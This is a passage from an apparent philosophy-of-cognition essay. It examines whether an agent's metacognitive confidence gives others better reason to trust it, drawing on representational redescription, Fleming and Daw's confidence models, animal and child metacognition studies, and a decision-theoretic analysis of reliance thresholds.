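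One of the critical studies, *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility*, compared children's drawings of a strange man, a man with a beard, and an ordinary man, the last of which the experimenter interrupted. Young children could make changes in the middle of a drawing, which they should not be able to do if they could only run through a fixed list of steps from start to finish. However, *Relationships between procedural rigidity and interrepresentational change in children's drawing behavior* concludes that a rigid routine could still hold back one kind of change.

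Success on such a task is good evidence that a child can use the parts of what she knows, but failure is harder to interpret. A four-year-old who draws her usual man when asked to draw one who does not exist may be unable to change her drawing procedure, or she may not have understood the request. The same caution applies to any agent that H tests for flexible knowledge.

### Does language come first?

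Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that humans can learn language partly because they can already redescribe what they know. They suggested that some other mammals may share this ability, while hamsters, sea slugs and standard neural networks lack it. Dennett suspected instead that children learn to redescribe what they know by learning to talk.

His story begins with a mother who says "Hot!" and "Don't touch the stove!" The child repeats the sounds near the stove, and at other times too, with little idea of what they mean. Once she has the habit of commenting on what she does, she has something she can remember and compare apart from the activity itself. The labels gradually become meaningful, and eventually she no longer needs to say them aloud.

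Dennett compares words to the ticks someone might put on shoeboxes while searching thousands of them for a key. Ticking each box after looking inside lets the searcher see which boxes are done instead of having to remember. A smudge would not work, because some boxes might already have one. A label has to be distinctive and easy to recognise, and words are both. He argues that an animal without words can be skilled at dealing with something and still be unable to think about that skill. For example, a polar bear copes with snow far better than a lion would, but it cannot think about snow in general.

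Dennett called these ideas hunches, and he allowed that children might have an inborn tendency to label things internally. He also conceded that children in Karmiloff-Smith's research do not always use language on the task. His proposal needs only an indirect link, in which practice with language builds a general skill that children then use silently. This makes the proposal hard to refute, but also harder to test.

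If Dennett were right, only creatures with language would have knowledge for the system in the full sense. Yet animals without language can decline trials they would probably fail, and researchers have found confidence signals in the brains of rats. These animals would then have the capacity Muntean wants from a trustworthy agent without the kind of knowledge he uses to explain it.

### A theory without a working model

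Abrahamsen had a more practical complaint. She divided cognitive scientists into priests, who contemplate abstract ideas, and engineers, who build working models. She wrote that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had an insight and the inspiration for a model but no concrete design.

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's most definite suggestion was to adapt a technique called skeletonisation by applying it to a copy of a trained network. In skeletonisation, an engineer measures how much each unit contributes and removes the least useful ones. The original network would keep performing the task, and the smaller copy would be easier to manipulate or apply elsewhere.

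Abrahamsen thought this was their most original idea but doubted that it would work. If a network has merged the steps of a procedure, removing units may leave the steps just as merged in the smaller network. The copy also wouldn't be much use in a new area, because someone would have to put back the missing units and train them.

She also doubted that children copy whole networks. In an experiment she had run with Barbara Landau, many six-year-olds who had to use dolls to show a grandmother chose a child and a grey-haired woman, and left out the parent in between. They seemed to have copied their idea of a mother and made her older. That idea is a single item of knowledge, equivalent to one pass through a network.

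Her alternative does not require redescription. Paloma already has concepts of a head, an arm and a leg, which she used when she first learned to draw. Later she acquires a process that can match those concepts to the parts of her drawing routine, which lets her leave out a leg. She is using old representations in a new way, without forming a new representation of drawing. In a commentary on Karmiloff-Smith's book, Carassa and Tirassa similarly argue that her theory concerns how a system uses its knowledge, not how it represents it. If they are right, H can be only about what an agent can do with its knowledge, regardless of how the agent stores it.

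In the doctoral thesis *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription*, Brook examined networks that add units as they learn, and noted that modellers had largely neglected the question of how knowledge becomes flexible and transferable. More recently, Andrew Lampinen and McClelland used a pattern of activity in one network to set the strengths of the connections in a second, which then played a game. Because the pattern represents a whole strategy, a third network can learn to transform it, for instance from a winning strategy into a losing one. After practising on some games, the third network could do this for others.

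This comes close to giving a system access to its own knowledge, but McClelland points out that Lampinen did the redescribing when he designed the system, whereas the children Karmiloff-Smith describes do it for themselves. McClelland wrote in 2021, before today's language models, that no existing network design had captured that ability.

### Networks that bet on other networks

Another line of modelling leaves the first network's knowledge as it is and adds a second network to judge it. *Know Thyself* (2010), by Antoine Pasquali, Bert Timmermans and Axel Cleeremans, develops this idea. The first network learns a task. The second receives information about the first one's processing and learns to bet high when the first network's answer is likely to be right and low when it is likely to be wrong.

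Three simulations modelled experiments in which people had bet on their own answers. One was about blindsight, in which a patient with damage to the visual part of the brain guesses correctly about things he says he cannot see. Such a patient may still fail to bet high on his correct guesses. The others were about learning the rules of an artificial grammar and choosing cards from rewarding or costly decks. The networks' bets fitted the human data well. The simulations show that a fairly simple mechanism can produce good performance without good betting, but the good fit does not prove that human brains work this way.

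A high rate of correct bets can also mislead. Suppose the first network has just started learning to recognise ten digits and is right 10 per cent of the time. A second network that always bets low will be correct 90 per cent of the time, but its bets will not help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

The opposite can happen in the left-or-right case. When sigma is 1, the answer is right about 92 per cent of the time if the signal is more than 0.62 from zero, and still about 65 per cent of the time if it is closer. A second network rewarded only for correct bets would therefore always bet high. Its knowledge would be useful to H only if it reported the two probabilities or faced a large enough penalty for losing a high bet.

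Muntean cites a later paper from the same group, *Higher Order Thoughts in Action* (2012), when he describes confidence as a second-order process. In its subtitle, consciousness is "an unconscious re-description process". Redescribing knowledge and judging its reliability appear together in this literature, which may be why he moves from redescription to reliability without an argument.

### From usable knowledge to confidence

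Muntean cites Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's contrast to support ranking confidence as a higher level of knowledge than accuracy. The contrast can support him only if knowledge for the system includes an estimate of its own reliability. Using a piece of information in other processes, examining or reporting it, and estimating how reliable it is are three abilities, and an agent can have any one of them without the others.

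Lashley's rat can use what it knows about the maze to guide new movements, but it cannot describe the maze and may have no idea how good its memory of the route is. Karmiloff-Smith's own levels allow for a similar case, since a child at E1 can work on the parts of a skill before she can report them.

Being able to report what it knows does not give a system an estimate of how reliable that knowledge is, either. Imagine a six-year-old who believes that things balance in the middle and applies this rule to every block. She can explain it, teach it to her brother and use it on a new toy. But she is just as sure about a block with metal hidden in one end as about an ordinary one, so her confidence is no guide to when she will be wrong. By Karmiloff-Smith's standard, she has advanced well beyond the four-year-old who pressed on the block and hoped it would balance, but she still does not meet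 Muntean's requirement.

A betting network shows the reverse. The second network can give a good estimate of whether each of the first network's answers is right, even if the first network's knowledge is still too interwoven for any other process to use part of it, or for anything to report how it reaches an answer. Similarly, people with a name on the tip of their tongue may judge correctly that they know it, and would recognise it at once, but be unable to produce it.

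Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner distinguished several ways in which knowledge can be explicit, in a 1999 paper whose abstract is on PhilArchive. They argue that if a higher aspect of some knowledge is explicit, the lower aspects must be too. On that view, a person who explicitly knows *that she knows* Paris is the capital of France must also explicitly represent the fact about Paris. This possible objection does not rule out the betting network, because a bet that "this answer is right" need not represent what the answer is about or how the agent reached it.

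Redescription could still help an agent judge itself by giving it a second way to reach an answer. Suppose an agent has two methods for the left-or-right task, each right 84 per cent of the time, and the methods err independently. They will agree on about 73 per cent of questions, and when they agree they will be right about 96 per cent of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The agent could therefore be confident when the methods agree and unsure when they disagree.

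But redescription does not provide that independence, because it works on knowledge the agent already has, and any error in the original is likely to pass into the new version. If the second method is a perfect copy of the first, the two always agree but are right only 84 per cent of the time, so their agreement gives the agent no information. An agent that checks its answers against its own redescribed beliefs may become more confident in its mistakes.

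Muntean could apply the contrast only to information about reliability. In the left-or-right case, an agent that answers by the signal's sign alone contains this information, in the signal's distance from zero, but does not use it. An agent that says "unsure" when the signal is close to zero does use it, even if it cannot take apart or describe anything else it knows. This is a coherent version of knowledge for the system, and an agent with a betting network would have it. But saying that H should trust only agents with this kind of knowledge restates the metacognitive account, so the contrast cannot then be a reason to accept that account.

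## How can an agent estimate its own reliability?

An agent that says "unsure" when its signal is close to zero judges its answer by the same signal that produced it. This is the simplest of three models of confidence that Fleming and Daw compare. The other two give the agent more information, so it can conclude that its answer was probably wrong. Muntean draws on Fleming and Daw's work for his metacognitive account.

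In all three, the agent uses its internal signals and its beliefs about how noisy they are to work out its confidence (z) that its answer a matches the world w. It starts out treating left and right as equally likely.

### One signal for the answer and the confidence

In the first-order model, the agent answers by the sign of its signal, here called X_act, as in the left-or-right case. It then applies Bayes' theorem to the same signal, which gives

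z = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X_act| / σ²))

Only the signal's distance from zero matters, so signals of 0.3 and −0.3 lead to opposite answers with the same confidence.

Confidence in this model never falls below 0.5, so the agent can be very unsure of an answer but can't believe that it is probably wrong. A signal of exactly zero gives a confidence of 0.5, and any other signal gives more. For the agent to think "right" was probably the wrong answer, its signal would have to be negative, but then it would have answered "left". This assumes that the agent always chooses the likelier answer. If a correct "right" paid ten times as much as a correct "left", an agent might sensibly answer "right" while believing that the object probably pointed left.

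### Evidence that arrives after the answer

People often realise a moment too late that they have pressed the wrong button. The post-decisional model allows for this by adding a further signal, X_pos, which arrives after the answer:

X_conf = X_act + X_pos

z = 1 / (1 + e^(−2a·X_conf / σ²))

Here a is +1 for "right" and −1 for "left", and the new signal, X_pos, is as noisy as the first. Suppose σ is 1 and X_act is 0.3, so the agent answers "right" with a confidence of 0.65. If X_pos is then −1, the two signals add up to −0.7 and the agent's confidence in "right" drops to 0.20. An agent that could revise every answer when its confidence in it fell below 0.5 would be right 92 per cent of the time instead of 84 per cent.

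The agent learns nothing from having answered "right", because the total already includes everything that led to that answer. Fleming and Daw point out that this holds only if the agent remembers the first signal perfectly. Someone who has forgotten why she made a decision but remembers what she decided still has some evidence about what she saw.

### A second signal and the agent's own answer

In the second-order model, the agent no longer has X_act when it assesses its answer. It has a separate signal, X_conf, and it knows which answer it gave. Fleming and Daw first explain the model with two people, one who answers and one who rates the answer, and then apply the same calculation within a single person.

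Both signals are centred on w. Their noise levels are σ_act and σ_conf, and their correlation is rho (ρ), so their covariance matrix is

| | X_act | X_conf |
|---|---|---|
| X_act | σ_act² | ρ·σ_act·σ_conf |
| X_conf | ρ·σ_act·σ_conf | σ_conf² |

Rho is the correlation between the noise in the two signals. If rho is 0, the second signal can be accurate even when the first is badly off. If rho is 1 and the noise levels are equal, the two signals are identical and the model reduces to the first-order model.

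The agent combines its two pieces of information by Bayes' theorem:

P(w | X_conf, a) ∝ P(w | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, w)

The first factor is the probability of a given state of the world, given the second signal. The second is the probability that the agent would give the answer it gave if the world were in that state. To find this second factor, the agent infers what its lost signal, X_act, could have been. Given X_conf and w, X_act is normally distributed with mean w + ρ(σ_act/σ_conf)(X_conf − w) and variance (1 − ρ²)σ_act². The probability of answering "right" is the share of that distribution above zero.

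Suppose both noise levels are 1, rho is 0, the agent has answered "right", and its second signal is −1.5. By itself, that signal favours left by about 20 to 1. But the agent answers "right" 84 per cent of the time when the object points right and 16 per cent of the time when it points left, so the answer favours right by about 5.3 to 1. Dividing 20 by 5.3 gives odds of about 3.8 to 1 for left. The agent's confidence in its own answer is therefore about 0.21, a value the first-order model cannot produce.

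How often an agent notices its errors in this way depends on σ_conf and rho. In the table, σ_act is always 1, so the agent is wrong 16 per cent of the time. It notices an error if its confidence in the wrong answer is below 0.5.

| σ_conf | Rho | Share of errors the agent notices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 94% |
| 1 | 0 | 57% |
| 2 | 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | None |

A closer link between the two signals makes the agent worse at noticing errors, because a correlated second signal tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. But this isn't true in every model. Fleming and Daw mention a model of memory in which a higher correlation makes confidence more informative, and they suggest experiments to decide between the two models.

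Error detection also produces false alarms. With both noise levels at 1 and rho at 0, the agent gets 16 of 100 answers wrong. It doubts about 9 of those, but also about 3 of the 84 correct answers. If it reversed every answer it doubted, it would still make about 10 errors.

### What the agent believes about itself

The calculation assumes that the agent knows how noisy its signals are. Suppose that σ_act is really 1 but the agent believes it is 0.5, a value at which 98 per cent of its answers would be correct. If it answers "right" and then receives a second signal of −1.5, it gives its answer a 0.68 probability of being correct, instead of the 0.21 it would give if it knew the true σ_act. The second signal is equally strong evidence against the answer in both cases, but the agent's overestimate of its own accuracy outweighs it.

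To estimate the reliability of a single answer, a second-order agent needs an estimate of its general reliability. H can estimate A's general reliability from A's record, and A may have to do the same. Fleming and Daw leave open how people form beliefs about their own reliability. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024) describes an experiment in which false feedback about how people had scored relative to others changed their confidence but not their accuracy or speed. Someone who has heard too much praise may therefore be overconfident even if nothing is wrong with her signals.

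The model also predicts that answering first should make confidence more informative, because the answer is evidence. In an experiment that Fleming and Daw cite, people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied earlier. Those who decided before rating their confidence were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones than those who rated first. Fleming lists two later studies with similar results. But Filevich, Koß and Faivre (2020), in *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance*, found that response-related signals made people more confident without making their confidence more informative.

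### Blindsight and rapid error detection

Fleming and Daw separated the signals mainly because people can answer well without knowing when they are right, and can notice a mistake almost as soon as they make it.

In blindsight, patients do much better than chance in the blind part of their visual field but usually call their answers guesses. One well-known patient, GY, sometimes expressed high confidence, but according to *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, his confidence was generally a poor guide to whether he was right. The same paper simulates the damage by reducing activity in the first layer of a neural network to a hundredth of its normal level. The network still discriminated well, but its confidence no longer predicted which answers were correct.

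In the second-order model, such a patient has a fairly clear X_act and a very noisy X_conf. The noise in X_conf explains why his confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not why it is low. If rho were 0 and X_conf carried no information, an agent that knew its σ_act was 1 would report a confidence of 0.84 every time. A patient who says he is guessing must therefore also underestimate his own accuracy. Not all patients do this. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* cites a patient who bet as much on his answers in the blind field as on those in the intact field.

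Conversely, confidence can track accuracy even in people whose answers are no better than chance. In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) asked 450 people to judge whether items followed a set of rules. They used some of each person's answers to find those who performed at chance. On the remaining answers, these people were still no more accurate than chance, but they were reliably more confident when they were right. An agent that based both its answers and its confidence on one signal could not do this, because a signal too poor to guide its answers would also be too poor to guide its confidence. An agent with a second, better signal could, although it is puzzling that it would not use that signal to answer.

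Rapid error detection also needs more than one signal. When people make choices under time pressure, scalp electrodes record a distinctive response to mistakes. Fleming says this response peaks about 100 milliseconds after the wrong action, before anyone has told the person it was wrong. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, argue that confidence and error detection both rely on processing that continues after the decision. This fits the post-decisional model. Fleming and Daw reply that people detect some errors so quickly that evidence against the answer may have been building up in parallel, as in the second-order model.

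### Measuring self-assessment apart from accuracy

Researchers who compare how well people judge their own answers have to separate this ability from how good the answers are. A natural measure is the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. This probability is the area under the type 2 ROC curve, and its chance level is 50 per cent.

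The difficulty is that the measure rises with accuracy. If two first-order agents both use their single signal perfectly, but one has a σ of 1 and the other a σ of 2, the first gives the correct answer higher confidence about 80 per cent of the time and the second only about 66 per cent. The second scores lower only because its signal is noisier, since neither agent could assess itself any better with the signal it has.

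The usual solution is to compare an agent with an ideal first-order agent. Psychologists measure performance on the task itself with d′, which in the left-or-right case is the distance between the centres of the two distributions divided by σ. The first agent, with a σ of 1, has a d′ of 2, and the second, with a σ of 2, has a d′ of 1. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal first-order agent would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 for both agents. If an agent had a σ of 1 but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only as well as the second agent's, its M-ratio would be about 0.5.

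An M-ratio above 1 means that confidence contains more information than the answer does. No first-order agent can produce such a ratio, yet Fleming and Daw report that these values are common in real data. Some researchers had attributed them to estimation errors, but a second signal would explain them.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets. All of them fell, as they should, when he deliberately made some confidence ratings less informative. The simpler measures rose strongly as the task became easier. The M-ratio was much less affected by difficulty, but it overcorrected slightly, so people seemed a little worse at judging themselves on easier tasks.

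People's scores also change from day to day, which is a more serious problem for a truster. In data from 70 people over six days, Rahnev found that the M-ratio had a reliability of only 0.42 with 400 answers per estimate and 0.16 with 50. Perfect reliability would be 1, and anything below 0.5 usually counts as poor. Agreement was much better between odd-numbered and even-numbered answers, so noise in the measures can't be the whole explanation. People may vary from one day to the next, or they may be so alike that small fluctuations change their ranking. In either case, one day's M-ratio is weak evidence that A is better than someone else at judging its own answers.

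Some of the remaining trouble may come from assuming that signals have normally distributed noise. In *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Knecht, Franz and Meyen are testing alternatives based on information theory, which do not need that assumption.

### Does self-monitoring require a concept of mind?

None of the three models includes a concept of belief or knowledge. The agent only has to calculate, or behave as if it had calculated, the probability that its answer was right. Some philosophers and psychologists think this falls short of metacognition. On their metarepresentational view, a creature that monitors its own thinking must represent its mental states *as* mental states, which requires concepts such as "belief" and "knowledge".

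In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), the philosopher Joëlle Proust distinguishes conceptual metacognition, which uses beliefs about oneself and the task, from procedural metacognition, which instead uses features of the processing itself, such as how quickly an answer comes or how many alternatives compete with it. The agent learns from experience which of these features have accompanied success. These features then produce feelings, such as uncertainty, that guide what the agent does next.

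Proust's best evidence comes from young children. In one experiment she describes, children of three and a half learned which object went with which animal, then tried to pick the right object from four and rated their confidence on a row of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for the pairs they remembered than for those they had forgotten. But when they had chosen correctly, they looked longer at the faces that stood for high confidence. They apparently had information about their own accuracy that they couldn't yet report. In another study, three-year-olds were able to skip visual tests they found hard, and this ability was unrelated to how well they understood other people's false beliefs.

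Infants show something similar. In *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, Goupil and Kouider (2016) let 12- and 18-month-olds point to the box where they thought a toy was hidden. The toy was out of reach in a secret pocket, so the researchers could measure how long each infant kept searching. Search time depended both on whether the infant had pointed to the correct box and on how long the infant had had to remember it. Proust takes this as evidence against the simpler explanation that infants search longer when their memory of the toy is stronger. But memories can differ in strength after the same delay, and a stronger memory would make an infant both more accurate and more persistent. In that case, the infant would be a first-order agent, using one signal for both pointing and searching.

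### Confidence in rats

In an experiment that Proust describes, Kepecs and Mainen gave rats a mixture of odours and rewarded them for identifying the stronger one. The reward came only after several seconds, and a rat could give up waiting and start again. Rats waited longer when they had chosen correctly. Before any reward arrived, the activity of about a fifth of the neurons recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, predicted whether the choice was correct. The rats weren't simply responding to how often a mixture had brought a reward, because they behaved differently after right and wrong choices about the same mixture.

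The neurons also showed a pattern that researchers often treat as a sign of confidence. As the odours became easier to tell apart, the activity associated with confidence rose after correct choices and fell after errors. Fleming and Daw show that all three of their models produce this pattern when confidence is plotted against stimulus strength, so we can't conclude from it that rats have a second signal.

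In a more informative experiment that Fleming reviews, researchers inactivated the rats' orbitofrontal cortex. The rats' waiting became a worse guide to their accuracy, but their choices were as good as before. So the process behind the waiting must be at least partly separate from the one that makes the choice. The waiting process could still read the same signal with added noise, which would count as a second-order system with a high rho.

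The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts much of this evidence but denies that it involves metacognition. He thinks a feeling of uncertainty is directed at the world, like curiosity, and moves an animal to seek information without the animal monitoring its own mind. He also argues that if prediction and feedback were enough for metacognition, the system that controls our limbs would have it too. Proust replies that the automatic feedback in limb control drives movement directly, whereas metacognition produces conscious feelings that the whole animal can use or ignore when deciding whether to keep remembering or searching.

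Her reply makes metacognition depend on consciousness, which is harder to establish in a rat than waiting time. Fleming draws a distinction that doesn't depend on consciousness, between an agent's uncertainty about the world ("was that left or right?") and its uncertainty about its own decision ("was my answer correct?"). He counts only the second as metacognition, and admits that tests in which an animal may decline a trial often fail to separate the two. In the first-order model, they can't be distinguished numerically, because the probability that the object points right is also the probability that the answer "right" is correct. Whether or not the rat has metacognition, someone who knew its habits could use its waiting time to tell which of its choices to rely on.

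### Confidence that can be shared

Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) argue in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* that people need an explicit view of their own reliability to work together, even if animals can regulate their own behaviour without one. They divide metacognition into two systems. System 1 works automatically within one individual. For instance, the brain can give less weight to a visual estimate when the neurons behind it give conflicting signals. System 2 puts some of this information into a form that a person can report, so that two people can decide whose judgement to follow. For example, a hunter can tell his companion how good a view he has of a rabbit, information she can't get from her own brain.

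Shea and colleagues cite experiments in which pairs of people made better joint judgements about what they had seen when they shared how confident they were. The researchers think many animals have the first system but that the second is probably unique to humans. A confidence signal in a rat's brain might trigger waiting directly, without the rat learning what the signal means. On Shea and colleagues' definition, even the first system must represent a property of a cognitive process, such as its reliability, so they don't count every kind of feedback as metacognition.

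This division helps explain why three-year-olds' eyes can be a better guide to their accuracy than their confidence ratings. It also fits an experiment that Fleming describes. Explicit confidence judgements got worse when people did a second task that involved thinking about other people's minds, but not when the second task was equally demanding and of a different kind. In the same series of studies, people who were better at understanding others gave more informative confidence ratings, but they did no better when they expressed confidence through the kind of gamble used with animals. The metarepresentational view may therefore be right about explicit confidence but not about monitoring in general.

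Reported confidence also has weaknesses. Shea and colleagues suggest that people sometimes have direct access to information about their reliability and sometimes infer it from indirect cues, which leaves more room for error. Rahnev's later review, *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (2026), cites memory research showing that people are more confident of remembering words in large type, although the size makes almost no difference to what they recall. He also describes a task in which people judged which of two overlapping striped patterns had the stronger contrast. Increasing the contrast of both patterns made people more confident even when their accuracy stayed the same.

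But such cases are rare, and their effects are often moderate. Confidence usually rises and falls with accuracy. In *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments*, people judged a sound's location or pitch and bet on their answers. Their bets closely tracked the uncertainty in a hearing model's estimates for the same sounds.

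## Does an agent's confidence give others better reason to trust it?

Since confidence tends to track accuracy, someone who hears how sure A is learns something about whether A's answer is right. The metacognitive account depends on this. In the formula that Muntean calls Confidence-Trust, H's trust in A is rational when

P(a = w, a, M, θ, X_act) ≤ P(a = w | a, M, θ, X_act, X_conf)

The left-hand side is the probability from the accuracy account. The right-hand side is the probability that A's answer is correct given also X_conf, the signal behind A's confidence. Muntean takes the inequality to mean that A's confidence improves the accuracy of its representation of the world.

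The commas on the left cause the same problem as in the accuracy formula, and H can't observe either signal. The idea is easier to test in simpler terms. Let P(correct) be the share of A's answers that are correct, and P(correct | c) the share that are correct among the answers A gives with confidence c. Muntean's condition then compares P(correct) with P(correct | c).

### Why confidence leaves average accuracy unchanged

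By the law of total probability, A's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy at each level of confidence, weighted by how often A reports that level:

P(correct) = Σ P(c) × P(correct | c)

If A is right more often than its overall average when it is sure, it must be right less often than that average when it is unsure. If A's answers stay the same, telling H how sure A is of each one cannot make more of them correct.

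This makes the inequality a poor test however H applies it. If H compares averages, the two sides are always equal and every agent passes, even one that picks its confidence at random. If the inequality has to hold at every level of confidence, the only agents that pass are those whose confidence is useless, because numbers can't all be at least as large as their average unless they are all the same. If "at least" were changed to "more than", no agent would pass on either reading.

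H could instead apply the inequality to one answer at a time. This at least favours the answers that A is surer of, but it sets no minimum. An agent with a sigma of 10 in the left-or-right case is right only 54 per cent of the time. Its confidence is calibrated and slightly useful, but reaches 60 per cent on only about 4 per cent of questions. Under Muntean's condition, H could rationally trust any answer that this agent considers at least 54 per cent likely to be right, even when the stakes are high.

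Muntean also writes that, according to the literature on metacognition, self-monitoring improves an agent's accuracy and predictive performance. It can do so if the agent acts on what it learns. Suppose an agent with a sigma of 1 takes a second, independent look whenever its confidence is below 90 per cent, then bases its answer on the sum of the two signals. It looks twice at about 52 per cent of questions, and its accuracy rises from 84 to 91.8 per cent. Looking twice at every question would raise its accuracy to only 92.1 per cent.

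Baer and Kidd, in *Learning with certainty in childhood* (2022), review evidence that animals and children benefit in this way. Monkeys that could decline a memory test scored higher on the tests they chose to take. Fifth-graders whose confidence about maths questions was better calibrated did better in maths and had improved more by eighth grade, although this correlation may have other causes. In both cases, the benefit comes from control, such as skipping a test or studying harder, but Muntean's formula does not require control. If A only reports its confidence, any benefit must come from what H does with the report.

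### Which answers to rely on

Suppose A has a sigma of 1 and reports calibrated first-order confidence, which it computes from the same signal as its answer. Out of 100 answers, it gives about 48 with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 46 of those (96 per cent) are correct. Of the other 52, 38 (73 per cent) are correct. A's overall accuracy is still 84 per cent.

If H gains £1 from relying on a correct answer and loses £9 from relying on a wrong one, an answer must have a 90 per cent chance of being correct for H to break even. If H doesn't know how confident A is in each answer, H should not rely on A, because relying on every answer would lose about 59p per question. If H does know, H can rely on only the 48 confident answers and gain about 30p per question, averaged over all 100.

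How much A's confidence is worth depends on the stakes. The table gives H's average result per question when a correct answer gains £1.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Threshold | Relying on every answer | Relying only on answers that reach the threshold | Share of answers that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 0.5 | 68p | 68p | 100% |
| £4 | 0.8 | 21p | 44p | 67% |
| £9 | 0.9 | −59p | 30p | 48% |
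| £99 | 0.99 | −£14.87 | 5p | 10% |

When the loss only equals the gain, A's confidence is worth nothing. First-order confidence never falls below 0.5, so H should rely on A every time. An agent that can detect its own errors would be more useful, since H could drop the answers the agent doubts. At very high stakes, confidence is worth little because so few answers reach the threshold. It is worth most, about 39p per question, when the loss is 5.3 times the gain. Relying on every answer then just breaks even, so A's accuracy alone gives H no reason to use or avoid A.

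All these figures assume that H can skip a question without losing anything, but a passenger in a moving car, for example, cannot usually ignore the driver's less confident decisions.

### A threshold for each answer

The example suggests a better definition. H applies the threshold to each answer, given A's confidence in it, instead of asking whether confidence improves A's accuracy. H's reliance on an answer is then rational when

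P(a = w | a, c, E) ≥ T

Here c is the confidence A reports, E is H's other evidence about A, including its record, and T is the threshold that the stakes set, L / (L + G). The agent with a sigma of 10 now fails at almost any threshold above 0.6. If an agent reports its confidence at random, H should rely on it exactly as much as its record supports, because the reported confidence gives H no information.

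If A reports no confidence, c drops out and the condition becomes the accuracy account. An agent that reports no confidence and has a sigma of 0.5 is right 98 per cent of the time, so H can rely on it when the threshold is 0.9. The repaired definition therefore doesn't require self-assessment for trust. It treats A's confidence as further evidence about whether A's answer is right, and H can do without that evidence if A's record is good enough.

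Muntean might object that he was defining trust in an agent, and that this is only a rule for relying on answers. But H can trust A more generally by adopting a policy of consulting A and acting on whatever answers reach the threshold. In the example with £9 at risk, that policy is worth 30p per question, even though more than half of A's answers are ones H should not act on.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it, as Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and so had Janina Hosiasson in her 1931 paper "Why do We Prefer Probabilities Relative to Many Data?".

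The proof is short. Let x be an option, such as relying on A's answer or leaving it alone, and let U(x | c) be the payoff H expects from x after hearing confidence c. Then

max over x of Σ P(c) × U(x | c) ≤ Σ P(c) × max over x of U(x | c)

On the left, H picks one option for every question. On the right, H picks the best option after hearing each report. H can't expect to do worse on the right, because H could always ignore the reports and choose the same option every time. H expects to do better if there is some chance that a report will change the decision. In the £9 example, the left-hand side is zero, which H gets by never relying on A, and the right-hand side is 30p.

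The proof uses the same law that contradicts Muntean's inequality. Hearing A's confidence leaves the average probability of a correct answer unchanged, but H gains because H can act differently when the probability is above that average than when it is below.

Good's theorem has conditions that a truster may not meet. The evidence must be free, but a patient may have to pay for a longer consultation to find out how sure her doctor is. Asking for the evidence must not affect the outcomes that H cares about, but a consultant who has to say how sure she is may give blander advice to be safe. Finally, the theorem shows only that H can expect a gain by H's own probabilities, so H may end up worse off if H misjudges what A's confidence means.

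### When the agent overestimates itself

Suppose the noise in A's signal has a variance of 1, but A believes it is 0.5. A still answers by the sign of its signal, so its accuracy is unaffected, but it overestimates the strength of its evidence. The odds it gives for each answer are the square of the true odds. When it says 90 per cent, or 9 to 1, the true odds are 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

| A's stated confidence | Share of such answers that are correct |
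|---|---|
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 91% |

If H treats these numbers as accurate with £9 at risk, H relies on 73 per cent of the answers instead of 48 per cent. About 92 per cent of the answers H relies on are correct, but the extra ones lose money, so H's profit falls from 30p to 13p per question. H would still be better off than without A, but once the possible loss is more than about 12.5 times the gain, H would do better to ignore A. With £99 at risk, trusting A's numbers would cost H £1.13 per question.

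A truster who knows the record can undo all of this, because A misjudges how strong its evidence is but is still surest of the answers that are most likely to be right. H can recover the full 30p by raising the threshold for A's stated confidence from 90 to about 98.8 per cent. In the terms used earlier, A's calibration is poor but its discrimination is unchanged.

H needs a fairly long record to make this correction. If A has said "90 per cent" 20 times and been right 15 times, H has good reason to suspect overconfidence, since a calibrated agent would be right 15 times or fewer only about 4 per cent of the time. But H has then learned about only one level of confidence. To correct the others without checking each of them, H must assume something about the cause of the error, such as that A always underestimates its noise by the same factor. And if A's noise changes, as it does when fog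 comes down, the old correction may no longer work.

H can still hand decisions to an agent that is a little overconfident, as Dorst and colleagues' example of the imperfectly calibrated expert showed. But at high stakes, H would lose money by letting the agent that halves its variance decide.

The agent can also correct its own confidence. Baer and Kidd describe a study in which learners who had made a series of lucky guesses became more confident than their later accuracy justified, which is one way an agent could come to underestimate its noise. In another study, kindergarteners' confidence became better calibrated after they received feedback on both their answers and their use of the confidence scale. If A can learn like this, a truster may gain more by telling A its results than by privately adjusting A's stated confidence.

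### How people judge confident witnesses

Jurors have to decide how much weight to give a witness's confidence, without a long record to check it against. Without other information, people assume that a confident witness is more likely to be right. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues tested what happens when people learn more about the witness.

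Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes two experiments. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure of her testimony or admitted some uncertainty. In half the versions she was wrong about a detail, placing a campus thief's departure an hour and a half too early. Students found the sure witness more credible than the hesitant one when the testimony contained no mistake, and less credible when it did. A hesitant prosecution witness who made a mistake was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a sure one who made none.

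In the other experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They first favoured the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the participants favoured the hesitant one.

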